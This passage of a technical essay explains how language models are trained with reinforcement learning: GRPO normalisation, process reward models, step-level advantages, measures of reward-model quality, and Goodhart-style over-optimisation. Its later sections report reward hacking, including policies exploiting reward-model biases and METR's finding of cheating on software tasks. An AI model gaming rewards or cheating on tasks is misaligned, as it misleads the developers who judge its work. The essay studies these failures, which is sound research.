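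There are also reasons to keep dividing by each group's standard deviation. The RLHF Book points out that when only one answer in a group is correct, the prompt is often hard and the policy has a lot to learn from it, and that removing the division gives that prompt less weight. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) gives mixed evidence from recommendation systems, where the reward was the share of people who had named an item. With 40 people, an item named by one person could earn the same advantage as an item named by all 40. One training run diverged after about 850 steps, but another setup, with a control on length, trained normally, and the division even helped. The paper treats its proof as a worst case, not a typical outcome.

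A developer can also divide by the standard deviation of a whole batch. If the early and later groups in the example were in the same batch, answer D would have an advantage of −2.43, and the later answers A and C would have 0.16 and −0.16. *STAR-GRPO* (2026) instead assesses each response twice and shrinks the advantages in groups where the assessments are unreliable. These methods reduce the influence of small differences, whether or not they are real, so they can't help the policy learn which of two good answers is better, which requires a more accurate reward model.

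### One score for a hundred steps

Suppose an AI agent takes 100 steps to plan and book a trip, and enters the wrong date at step 37. The booking fails and the reward is 0. GRPO gives every token in the attempt the same negative advantage, so the policy becomes less likely to repeat all 100 steps, including the 99 good ones.

This corrects itself over many attempts, because good steps also appear in successful attempts, but it can take a long time. If a step raises the chance of success from 50% to 55%, a researcher would need about 800 attempts with the step and 800 without it to measure that difference at twice its standard error. PPO's value function can assign each step its own advantage, but it has to learn from the same final scores.

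The original GRPO formula adds another distortion by averaging over the tokens of each response. A wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty per token of a 100-token one, so the policy learns to make its wrong answers longer. Liu, Chen and colleagues removed this averaging too. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found in experiments that training on incorrect responses contributed significantly to the growth in length.

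### People who label each step

A process reward model scores every step of a solution, whereas an outcome reward model scores only the finished solution. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known early process reward model. OpenAI researchers had a model based on GPT-4 write step-by-step solutions to competition mathematics problems, and paid people to mark each step as positive, negative or neutral. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, or about 67 labels per problem. The researchers collected 1,085,590 labels but discarded about a quarter of them, including those used to check the labellers' work. To qualify for the main phase, labellers had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions.

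The process reward model learned to predict whether each step was correct. To score a solution, it multiplied the probabilities for all the steps. Ten steps at 98% each give 0.82, but if one drops to 10%, the solution scores 0.08. The researchers then generated many solutions to each test problem, and the reward model chose a correct one for 78.2% of the problems. On recent science and mathematics exams, it chose a correct answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

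These two reward models had different training data, so the researchers ran a controlled comparison on smaller models, using the large process reward model instead of humans to label the data. Step labels gave better results than outcome labels at every amount of data. Earlier work on grade-school mathematics had found little difference between the two methods, which Lightman and colleagues attributed to the smaller number of step labels in that work. They never used their reward model to train a policy, so they showed that it could pick out good solutions but didn't test whether it was safe to optimise against.

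Step labels may take less extra effort than their number suggests. Labellers in the main phase stopped at the first mistake. Lightman and colleagues argue that someone without an answer key must look for the first mistake anyway to decide whether a solution is correct, so marking where it is adds little work. This matters for hard-to-verify tasks, where there is no answer key and an expert has to read the whole response in any case.

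But PRM800K relied on answer keys. The researchers mostly showed labellers solutions that the current reward model rated highly but whose final answer was wrong, since these had to contain a mistake that the reward model had missed. They estimated in simulation that choosing solutions this way made each label as useful as 2.6 labels on randomly chosen solutions. Labellers could also see the correct final answer. Without answer keys, finding useful examples would take more human time, and the labels would probably be less accurate.

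Correct steps are also harder to define outside mathematics. *PRO-Step* (2026), which trains models to answer questions by searching for documents, used a language model to label steps and a stronger model to check the labels. Their agreement beyond chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.82 for final answers, 0.52 for searches and only 0.12 for intermediate reasoning. If two judges barely agree on whether a piece of reasoning provides useful new information, training a policy on more labels of that kind won't improve it much.

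### Estimating a step by finishing the task many times

A program can estimate the value of a step without a person judging it. It stops a solution after the step, has a policy finish it several times, and calculates the fraction of completions that reach the correct answer. Researchers call this a Monte Carlo estimate. If six of eight completions succeed after step 3 and two of eight after step 4, the estimated chance of success drops from 0.75 to 0.25, so step 4 has an estimated advantage of −0.5.

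Small samples make these estimates noisy. The standard error of the −0.5 is about 0.22, and reducing it to 0.05 would take around 150 endings from each point. The labels can also be wrong because a policy sometimes recovers from a false step or fails after a good one. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) manually checked 450 automatic step labels for a model that writes software tests, and corrected 46 of them.

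This method needs no human step labels, but it needs a way to score every ending. *ScalePRM* (2025) identifies dependence on human labels or known answers as the main obstacle to training process reward models on a large scale. It instead has a model check each step several times and combines the verdicts. That removes the need for known answers, but several checks by the same model may repeat the same mistake.

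### Rewarding progress

In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) at Google and Carnegie Mellon University reward each step according to its advantage, which is the change it makes in the chance of success. Earlier automatic methods rewarded a step according to the chance of success after it, which mixes up the quality of the step with the quality of the position before it. Suppose one step lowers the chance of success from 0.60 to 0.55 and another, in a different attempt, raises it from 0.20 to 0.40. The earlier methods would give the harmful step the higher reward, while rewarding the advantage gives it −0.05 and the helpful step +0.20.

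It is less obvious which policy's chance of success the step rewards should measure. If they use that of the policy being trained, they add nothing on average, because the policy gradient already weights each step by its advantage under that policy. Adding α times that advantage only multiplies the gradient by 1 + α, as a higher learning rate would.

The researchers therefore measure progress with a different policy, called the prover, and combine it with the outcome reward. The effective reward for a step is

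Q^π(s, a) + α · A^μ(s, a),

where π is the policy in training and μ is the prover. A process advantage verifier is a model that learns to predict A^μ from Monte Carlo estimates, so that the prover doesn't have to finish every new solution many times.

The prover must be neither too weak nor too strong. One way to make a stronger prover is to let the policy try K times and count a success if any attempt is correct, which changes a success rate of q to 1 − (1 − q)^K. With K = 4, the step that raises the policy's chance of success from 0.20 to 0.40 raises the prover's from 0.59 to 0.87, so the step's advantage increases from 0.20 to 0.28. With K = 32, the prover almost always succeeds with or without the step, so the advantage is less than 0.001 and a useful step earns almost no more than an empty one. When the researchers rewarded steps by a strong prover's chance of success, the policy learned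 only to rephrase the question.

A prover can be weaker than the policy. In reinforcement learning with Gemma models of 2 and 9 billion parameters, the 2-billion-parameter prover worked best for policies of both sizes. Training with process advantage verifiers gave test accuracy more than 7% higher than training on outcomes alone, and reached the same accuracy with about a sixth of the samples. Earlier automatic process reward models had improved on outcome rewards by only 1–2%.

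All these results are for mathematics problems with known answers. *GRPO-VPS* (2026), which derives its step signal from changes in the model's beliefs, also reports higher accuracy than GRPO on mathematics, with answers about a third shorter. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* included a preregistered test of progress rewards with GRPO on agents, and they failed. The changes in the chance of success over an attempt normally can't add up to more than 1, but normalising the rewards at each step removes that limit.

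Process advantage verifiers need no human step labels, but they rely on a program that can score final answers reliably and with almost no effort. A ten-step solution with eight endings per step requires 80 final scores. People could not provide that many for essays or business plans. A reward model could, but a step's advantage is the difference between two average scores, and it is often small. Any bias that depends on the step, such as higher scores for essays that open confidently, would look like progress.

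### Step advantages from a trained model

Monte Carlo estimates are especially difficult for agents that act in the world, because an agent can't return to the moment before it sent an email or deleted a file and try again. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, show that a model that has already gone through reinforcement learning contains an estimate of each step's advantage. They call it the progress advantage:

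A*(s, a) = β · log[π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)].

Here π* is the best policy under the reward with its KL penalty, π_ref is the starting policy, and β is the strength of the penalty. The logarithm is 1.10 if training has raised a token's probability from 0.10 to 0.30, and −1.39 if training has lowered it from 0.20 to 0.05. Averaging or otherwise combining these token scores gives a score for a step or a whole attempt.

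The result follows from applying the formula for the best policy in RLHF to one state at a time, with the action value Q* in place of the reward: π* = π_ref · exp(Q*/β) / Z(s). Rearranging gives β · log(π*/π_ref) = Q* − β · log Z(s). The term β · log Z(s) is the value of the state when the KL penalty is subtracted from the reward, so the right-hand side is an advantage. It differs slightly from an ordinary advantage because its average over the policy's own actions is β times the KL divergence rather than zero.

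The formula still holds when the environment is unpredictable, for example when a customer replies or a website changes, because Q* already averages over what might happen next. Computing the advantage doesn't require knowing the value of the states that might follow, whereas recovering the reward for a single step would.

Oh and colleagues tested the score by having agents attempt each task eight times and choosing the attempt with the highest progress advantage. Averaged over four benchmarks, this raised the success rate from 33.1% for a typical attempt to 38.8% with Gemma4-4B, and from 54.7% to 62.1% with Qwen3.5-9B. Choosing with the best of the trained reward models gave 33.6% and 54.9%. The gains were largest on online shopping and airline customer service. On the other two benchmarks, the method did no better than a single attempt in which the model always chose its most probable next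 token. The researchers chose whichever way of combining token scores worked best for each task, which inflates the main results, but they report that one fixed method still did better than the alternatives.

The proof assumes that training has reached the best possible policy and that the starting policy is available. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that the first assumption is hard to test, because developers rarely publish enough about their training. They tested the second by training a small model on two puzzle games. In Sokoban, where moves have predictable results, scoring with the true starting policy found a successful attempt every time there was one. Scoring with a related base model instead was only 4.1 percentage points better than choosing at random. In FrozenLake, where moves sometimes fail by chance, every version fell well short of the best possible choice.

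The progress advantage requires no new labels, but people had to provide the judgements or answer keys behind the reward used in the original training run. The formula recovers advantages for that reward. If the reward model gave high scores to confident but unsupported claims, the progress advantage will also be high at the steps where the agent makes them.

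## The fine differences a reward model must capture

A reward model influences training only through the differences between its scores for responses to the same prompt. The real differences in quality shrink as the policy stops writing its worst responses. For example, a reward model for summaries may be useful early in training because it catches bad summaries, but later it has to rank good ones. Ranking the best summaries correctly matters most, because training moves the policy towards whatever scores highest.

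The evidence that responses become more alike is mostly indirect. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained one language model to write short stories and another to plan experiments. Long training led to mode collapse, in which a policy writes much the same response every time. In some runs, the reward model also eventually gave most responses close to the maximum score.

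The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives a clearer reason. Suppose the quality of the starting policy's responses to a prompt is spread evenly from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.29. With a perfect reward model and a penalty coefficient β of 0.1, the best policy's responses average 0.90 in quality, with a standard deviation of only 0.10.

The premise fits best when a policy trains for a long time on one kind of prompt and quality is a matter of degree. It can fail for long proofs, because two of them can be almost identical except for one sign error that makes one worthless. Differences in quality can also grow again when a developer gives the policy harder prompts.

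### Four measures of a reward model

Researchers use several measures of how good a reward model is:

- Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the response that people prefer. It ignores the size of the gap.
- Calibration is how well the gaps match people's behaviour. If a calibrated model predicts a 70% preference on each of a thousand pairs, people choose the predicted response in about 700 of them.
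- Reward variance is the average squared distance between the scores of a policy's responses to a prompt and their mean. It is low if the reward model gives all the likely responses nearly the same score.
- Advantage correlation is how closely the reward model's advantages follow those of a trusted judge within each prompt.

These measures can change independently. Multiplying every score by ten leaves accuracy and advantage correlation unchanged but multiplies the variance by 100. It also ruins calibration, because a gap of 0.8 becomes a gap of 8, which raises the predicted preference from 69% to over 99.9%.

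### Two reward models with equal accuracy

Suppose a policy writes four answers to a prompt equally often, and an expert scores them out of 100. One reward model, Top-swap, swaps the scores of the best two answers. Another, Bottom-swap, swaps the scores of the worst two.

| Answer | Expert | Top-swap | Bottom-swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 80 | 90 |
| B | 80 | 90 | 80 |
| C | 70 | 70 | 20 |
| D | 20 | 20 | 70 |

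The two reward models have the same accuracy, because each ranks five of the six pairs correctly, and the same variance, because they use the same four scores. But the correlation between their advantages and the expert's is 0.97 for Top-swap and 0.14 for Bottom-swap, which gives a terrible answer a fairly good score.

The formula for the best policy shows what each would teach. A smaller β means a weaker KL penalty.

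| Policy | Expert score with Top-swap | Expert score with Bottom-swap |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 65.0 | 65.0 |
| Optimum at β = 20 | 80.3 | 73.8 |
| Optimum at β = 10 | 81.5 | 81.2 |
| Optimum at β = 5 | 81.0 | 87.7 |
| Optimum with no penalty | 80.0 | 90.0 |

Top-swap trains the policy better when the penalty is strong, because it steers the policy away from answer D. When the penalty is weak, Bottom-swap is better because it ranks the best answer first. Top-swap's expert score also peaks and then falls slightly, a small case of over-optimisation. Accuracy doesn't distinguish these two reward models, and the advantage correlation at the start is higher for the one that ends up worse.

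### From proxy advantage to expert reward

Ye and Benton derive the advantage correlation from a simple question: if one training step uses the proxy reward, how much does the expert's average reward change? That average is the sum over responses of π(y|x) · R_exp(x, y), averaged over prompts. The expert's scores for particular responses don't change during the step, so only the probabilities matter:

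ΔJ_exp = E_x[Σ_y Δπ(y|x) · R_exp(x, y)].

They then assume that training raises or lowers each response's probability independently, in proportion to its current probability and its proxy advantage:

Δπ(y|x) ≈ η · π(y|x) · A_pr(x, y),

where η is the size of the step. Substituting this gives

ΔJ_exp ≈ η · E[R_exp(x, y) · A_pr(x, y)],

where the average runs over prompts and the policy's own responses. The change in expert reward is therefore proportional to the average of expert reward times proxy advantage. In the example, that average is 700 for Top-swap and 100 for Bottom-swap, so the first step with Top-swap raises the expert's score seven times as fast.

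Proxy advantages average zero for each prompt, so subtracting the expert's mean score for that prompt doesn't alter the result. This turns R_exp into the expert's advantage, A_exp. Dividing by the two standard deviations then removes the effect of scale and gives the advantage correlation:

ρ = E_x[ E_y[A_exp · A_pr] / (σ(A_exp) · σ(A_pr)) ].

Averaging within prompts matters because a reward model and an expert might both score every story about the sea higher than every story about an office. Their raw scores would then correlate across prompts even if the reward model couldn't tell a good sea story from a bad one.

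The derivation also gives the expected gain for a single prompt as the product of the step size, the correlation between the expert's and the proxy's scores, and the spread of each set of scores. As the policy's responses become more alike in quality, the spread of the expert's scores shrinks, and the correlation usually does too. Suppose a reward model's score is the expert's score plus an independent error with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the expert's scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the correlation is 0.89. If their standard deviation falls to 2 points, the correlation falls to 0.37, although the reward model is as precise as before.

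### Measuring the correlation, and what it misses

Ye and Benton found that they needed roughly 1,000 expert-graded samples to measure the correlation clearly. They used 16 stories for each of 50 prompts, and 16 experiment plans for each of 60 research proposals. If the true correlation is 0.3 and the samples are independent, the standard error is about 0.09 with 100 samples and about 0.03 with 1,000. Giving the same reward model different grading instructions changed the correlation by around 0.1, a difference that would often be undetectable with 100 samples.

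A developer can reuse one set of expert grades to compare any number of reward models. But the grades apply only to the policy that wrote the graded responses, so they go out of date as training changes that policy.

Even a well-measured positive correlation doesn't guarantee improvement. Ye and Benton report that training on a positively correlated proxy only sometimes raised the expert's reward. Their estimates of each step's effect were usually too optimistic, and often predicted gains while the expert's reward was falling. They suggest this is because quality can collapse suddenly, for example when responses become incoherent or far too long. The independence assumption is also unrealistic, since one update to a neural network changes the probabilities of many responses at once.

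A reward model's advantage correlation also depends on the policy. Top-swap's is 0.97 for the starting policy but −0.50 for the best policy at β = 5, even though its scores haven't changed. Once the policy rarely writes C or D, the correlation depends mainly on the order of A and B, which Top-swap gets wrong. Bottom-swap's correlation rises from 0.14 to 0.84 over the same range. In Ye and Benton's runs, the correlation generally fell during training, and fell faster for reward models that were easier to over-optimise. They found the correlation most useful for choosing between reward models built in similar ways.

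The experiments also used a stronger language model in place of a human expert. When it graded the same work repeatedly, its grades had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points out of 100. Human experts might be less consistent or disagree in more systematic ways.

### When a perfectly accurate reward model is a poor teacher

Accuracy concerns only the order of the scores, so a reward model can rank every response correctly and still give almost identical scores to the responses the model being trained is likely to produce. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that this makes training slow. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of the reward variance, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this lower bound ten times as long. The bound applies to true quality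 as well as to the proxy reward.

They also prove that an almost completely inaccurate reward model can train a policy quickly. For example, a model might give one good answer a very high score and rank the rest almost entirely wrongly. The policy will still move towards the good answer, and the order of the others hardly matters.

To test this, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, against several reward models. They used the scores from a separate reward model, called the gold reward, as the measure of true quality. Five of the reward models were trained on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and other models' responses. The researchers made another by compressing the gold reward's scores without changing their order, which gave it 100% accuracy but a variance of only 0.11. The five trained models had variances between 0.31 and 0.63 and ranked only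 59–66% of pairs of the policy's own responses correctly, but training against them raised the gold reward faster than training against the perfectly accurate model. For the first couple of passes through the data, one even worked better than training on the gold reward.

After one pass, the increase in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These coefficients come from a handful of reward models, including one built to be accurate but slow to improve the policy, so they don't show that accuracy is generally harmful. With longer training, inaccurate reward models also caused the gold reward to level off sooner or even fall. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which would undo the effect of shrinking all the scores by the same factor.

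Some reward errors can even help training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that a policy can get stuck on a mediocre answer if that answer is much more likely at the start than the best one. In a simulation, the best answer earned 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all the others −1. The policy first put nearly all its probability on the mediocre answer and then improved very slowly. When the mediocre answer wrongly earned −1 too, the policy went straight to the best one.

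That result qualifies the claim that a reward model must capture every fine difference. Errors among responses that already score below the policy's average usually do little harm, since training makes those responses rarer anyway. But undervaluing a mediocre answer helps only if the policy sometimes writes a better one, and a developer who doesn't know the true quality of the responses can't easily tell helpful errors from harmful ones.

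### Telling excellent from merely great

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that over-optimisation comes mainly from errors among the highest-scoring responses. They rank the starting policy's responses from 0 to 1 by true quality, and suppose that the reward model rearranges this ranking. If f⁻¹(u) is the true rank of the response that the reward model places at u, the best policy beats the starting policy with probability

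∫ f⁻¹(u) · e^(u/β) du / (β(e^(1/β) − 1)),

where the integral runs from 0 to 1. The exponential gives far more weight to responses near the top. With β = 0.1, the top tenth of the reward model's ranking carries 63% of the weight.

A perfect reward model then gives a win rate of 90%. Reversing the order of the worst half of the responses lowers the win rate by only about 0.2 percentage points, but reversing the best half lowers it to 60%. The KL divergence is the same in each case, so the whole drop comes from moving towards the wrong responses. Zhang and colleagues also calculate that ranking the top 40% correctly is enough for a nearly optimal result, even if the rest are ranked wrongly.

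The calculation assumes that the proxy score depends only on true quality. The scores of real reward models also depend on features such as length, so two equally good answers can get different scores. The result also doesn't make it safe to ignore bad responses, because the errors that matter include scoring a bad response near the top.

The researchers tested the idea with rubrics, which are written lists of criteria. GPT-4.1 wrote an initial rubric for each prompt, then compared two responses and added criteria that separated them. In one version both responses came from a good model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and in another from a great one, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Further versions used four pairs of great responses, either all from Gemini 2.5 Pro or from a diverse set of strong models. The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO, using a smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, to score responses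 against the rubrics. GPT-4.1 compared the trained model's responses with those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model.

The accuracy columns show how often the rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1 on pairs of responses from Qwen3-8B (strong pairs) and from the untrained policy (weak pairs).

| Rubrics | Health win rate | Finance win rate | Accuracy on strong pairs | Accuracy on weak pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
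| Prompt only | 21.7% | 37.2% | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| One good pair | 22.4% | 39.1% | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| One great pair | 26.5% | 42.2% | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Four great pairs | 31.4% | 48.9% | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Four great, diverse pairs | 34.4% | 49.6% | 47.9% | 69.8% |

Accuracy was about 20 percentage points lower on strong pairs than on weak pairs. A figure below 50% shows that the rubrics often failed to tell good responses apart, but not that they did worse than chance, because Zhang and colleagues counted ties as errors. Comparing great responses helped more with strong pairs, and comparing good ones helped more with weak pairs, as the theory predicts.

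The training results mostly follow the accuracy on strong pairs, but the version with diverse pairs gave the best policies even though it was slightly less accurate on strong pairs than the other four-pair version. Great responses may also help simply because they contain better information. In one medical example, the new criterion was that the answer should call for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis. This criterion helps the rubric rank answers more finely and also adds a fact that the first version lacked.

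GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results. Using one model for both was meant to keep a mismatch between two judges from confusing the comparison, but it means the win rates measure agreement with GPT-4.1. HealthBench is a more independent check because its criteria come from medical experts. Scores there rose from 0.300 with the initial rubrics to 0.351 with diverse great pairs.

### What benchmark scores predict

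To choose a reward model without running a full training experiment for each candidate, developers can use benchmarks, which usually measure accuracy. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts covering areas such as factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. For most of them, a reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four.

The benchmark predicts results well for best-of-N sampling, in which a policy writes several responses and the reward model picks one, without any further training. Across 113 reward models choosing among 16 responses, the correlation between benchmark scores and results was 0.87. Predictions for PPO were much weaker. Among 17 reward models, a low benchmark score was a rough sign that training would go poorly, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies if they suited the policy being trained.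 Some of the highest-scoring reward models did badly because they came from a different line of models than the policy. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend applying the recipe of a good reward model to one's own model rather than using the published reward model directly.

This difference makes sense, because best-of-N only needs the right response to come first. Razin and colleagues note that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N, but not always for reinforcement learning. Their experiment also shows that a benchmark made from other models' responses would have ranked the wrong reward model higher. The reward model trained only on other models' responses ranked 76% of pairs of those responses correctly, but only 59% of pairs from the policy it had to train. The one trained only on the policy's own responses scored 63% on other models' pairs and 66% on the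 policy's.

Developers have seen the same problem with other reward models. *Nemotron-Cascade*, a 2025 report on training reasoning models, found that a higher score on the original RewardBench did not necessarily mean better results after RLHF. The report gives more weight to how easily the policy can exploit a reward model. In *R-Align* (2026), two model judges had similar benchmark scores, but a policy trained with one kept improving while a policy trained with the other collapsed, even as its reward went up.

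A benchmark closer to the task may better predict how well a reward model trains a policy. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained policies with 17 reward models. Its own benchmark of cultural knowledge explained over 60% of the variation in the results, while a general multilingual benchmark explained less than 10%. But matching the prompts isn't always enough. Shang and colleagues trained four policies with 13 reward models and measured the reward models' accuracy on the training prompts, using the same gold reward that judged the policies. The correlation between accuracy and policy improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Ignoring errors that were unlikely to harm training usually improved the prediction, but not enough to make it reliable.

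### How much people's disagreement limits learning

A reward model can't learn a distinction that its labels don't contain. If 69% of people prefer one summary to another, even a perfect model of their preferences will predict a random person's choice correctly only 69% of the time.

The 73% agreement among InstructGPT's labellers is consistent with different limits on a reward model's accuracy. Labellers might agree completely on 46% of the pairs and choose at random on the rest, in which case no reward model could predict more than 73% of their choices. Or each labeller might have an 84% chance of siding with the majority on every pair, which would make the limit 84%. The InstructGPT reward models, at about 72%, could therefore have been about 1 or about 12 percentage points below the limit. Collecting several judgements of each pair would help to distinguish these cases.

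Fine differences also take more judgements to detect. If people split 69 to 31 on a pair, about 25 independent judgements are enough to put the preference two standard errors away from an even split. If they split 51 to 49, it takes about 10,000. A reward model can combine evidence from many similar pairs, so a developer doesn't need that many judgements of each one, but the total evidence needed still roughly quadruples each time the difference halves.

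More careful judges can change this if the disagreement comes from mistakes. Two medical answers might divide casual readers evenly, even though every doctor would see a large difference because one omits urgent imaging. Averaging repeated judgements can also help. If responses differ in quality by a standard deviation of 2 points and a judge's random error has a standard deviation of 4.5 points, two gradings of the same responses will correlate at only about 0.16. If each grading is instead the average of 16 independent ones, the correlation rises to about 0.76.

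### When the remaining differences are matters of taste

The argument for ever finer reward models depends on there always being a better response to find. For a short story, the remaining differences may be matters of taste, such as whether the ending is restrained or dramatic, and a reward model that scores one higher has only learned somebody's preference. If so, paying experts for finer judgements would be a waste.

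This objection is right about some differences, but the reward model still has to give nearly the same score to responses whose differences don't matter. If it consistently scores dramatic endings slightly higher, the policy will eventually write little else, even though readers were evenly divided.

Malik and colleagues test for this with prompts such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model should score every correct colour above every wrong one, with a larger gap between right and wrong answers than among the right ones. Scores of 2.1 for red, 1.9 for green and 0.5 for brown would pass. Scores of 2.1, 0.7 and 0.5 would keep the same order but strongly push the policy away from answering green during training.

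A reward model may also need to capture the taste of a single user. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, and reports that its scores predict the quality of the resulting policies better than those of other benchmarks. A preference that looks like noise across a group of readers may be stable for one person. Learning it requires judgements from that person or from people with similar taste, and more labels from everyone else would make it harder to detect.

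## Why a policy exploits a poor reward model

Training makes the policy more likely to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. A response can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and the training algorithm treats both cases alike because it receives only the score. Training therefore selects for the reward model's errors as well as for quality.

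Suppose again that each response's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and that both follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 10 points for quality and 5 for error. The variances are 100 and 25, so when a response scores above the mean, on average 80% of the excess comes from quality and 20% from error. If the reward model picks the highest-scoring of 16 responses, that response scores on average 19.7 points above the mean, with 15.8 from quality and 3.9 from error. With 1,000 responses, quality contributes 29.0 points and error 7.2.

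Selecting harder adds more error, but error stays at 20% of the gain in score as long as quality varies as much as before. Once the standard deviation of quality has fallen to 2 points, the variance of quality is 4 and the variance of the error is 25, so error makes up 86% of any further gain in score.

Even then, quality keeps rising slowly with the score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proves that this holds whenever quality and error are independent and both follow a bell curve. Random error of this kind wastes training effort but doesn't make the policy worse. Quality usually falls only when the reward model overrates something specific that the policy can learn to do more often.

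### One overrated response

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible responses. The policy writes each of the first two 49% of the time and the third 2% of the time. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward is 60% true quality and 40% a spurious score for something irrelevant, such as a confident tone. If the third response gets a spurious score of 1 and the others get 0, the rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, so the worst response has the highest reward.

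The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty shows what happens as the penalty coefficient β shrinks.

| Policy | Share of the overrated response | Average reward | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| Optimum at β = 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Optimum at β = 0.05 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Optimum at β = 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| Optimum with no penalty | 100% | 0.64 | 0.40 |

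Light optimisation mostly replaces the second response with the first, which is a real improvement, but stronger optimisation replaces both with the third. The reward rises throughout, so a developer who watches only the reward sees nothing wrong.

This reward model would also pass most tests before training. On the starting policy's responses, its scores have a correlation of 0.82 with true quality, and it ranks 92% of pairs of different responses correctly. If the third response had a starting probability of one in a million, the reward model would look almost perfect, but the best policy with no penalty would still write only that response. Low error on the training data therefore doesn't guarantee low regret, which is the shortfall in quality from the best possible policy. The error is an average over the responses people labelled, and optimisation changes which responses the policy writes.

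### Responses that labellers never saw

A real policy can also write responses that are not in the labelled data. Gao and colleagues use length as an example. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model may learn that length is good. The policy then writes answers far longer than any a labeller saw, and at some point the extra length stops helping. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies.

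In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured how far such habits can go by training policies on human preference data and comparing their outputs with that data. About 8% of the labelled answers from a chat assistant were lists, and labellers chose lists no more often than they rejected them. After training, about half of the policy's answers were lists. Labellers also slightly preferred longer summaries, and training doubled the length of the policy's summaries. When the reward was for factual consistency, the policy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers, because summaries with fewer claims tend to contain fewer mistakes.

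The general name for this problem is Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. The law applies to scores from programs as well as to reward models. In 2016, OpenAI researchers described an agent in a boat-racing game that drove in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the course. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated the length of software task that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR discarded those attempts, and over 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considers none of these figures robust.

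### Measuring over-optimisation with a gold reward

Stiennon and colleagues had seen quality fall as scores rose, but measuring the effect precisely would have taken a very large number of human judgements. Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, replaced the human labellers with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, whose score served as the gold reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as better. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing.

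They then optimised a policy against each proxy, either by best-of-n sampling or by reinforcement learning with PPO, and tracked the gold reward. Most of the PPO runs had no KL penalty.

To measure how much optimisation had taken place, they used d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n they calculated the divergence as log n − (n − 1)/n, a formula that later work showed to be an upper bound. The gain in gold reward followed two laws:

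- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimisation then reduces it. This β is not the coefficient of the KL penalty. Both coefficients depend on the reward model and must be fitted separately for each method.

With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain under the best-of-n law peaks at d = 2, where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero.

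| Responses to choose from (n) | KL divergence | d | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.00 | 4.00 | 0 |

With these constants, choosing from 16 responses gives 90% of the greatest possible gain. Choosing from 1,000 takes over 60 times as much compute but adds little to that gain. At d = 4, the chosen responses are on average no better than a single random one.

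Under the reinforcement learning law, the gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and falls to zero at e times that distance, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. For best-of-n, the gain falls to zero at four times the KL divergence of the peak. The reinforcement learning law can't hold very close to the starting policy, because it implies infinitely steep improvement there.

Gao and colleagues chose the formula for the best-of-n law using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it by running the experiment up to n = 60,000, and the results fitted the formula. This is good evidence for the shape of the curve in this setting, though they chose both formulas for their fit to the data, not because a theory predicted them.

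### What moves the peak

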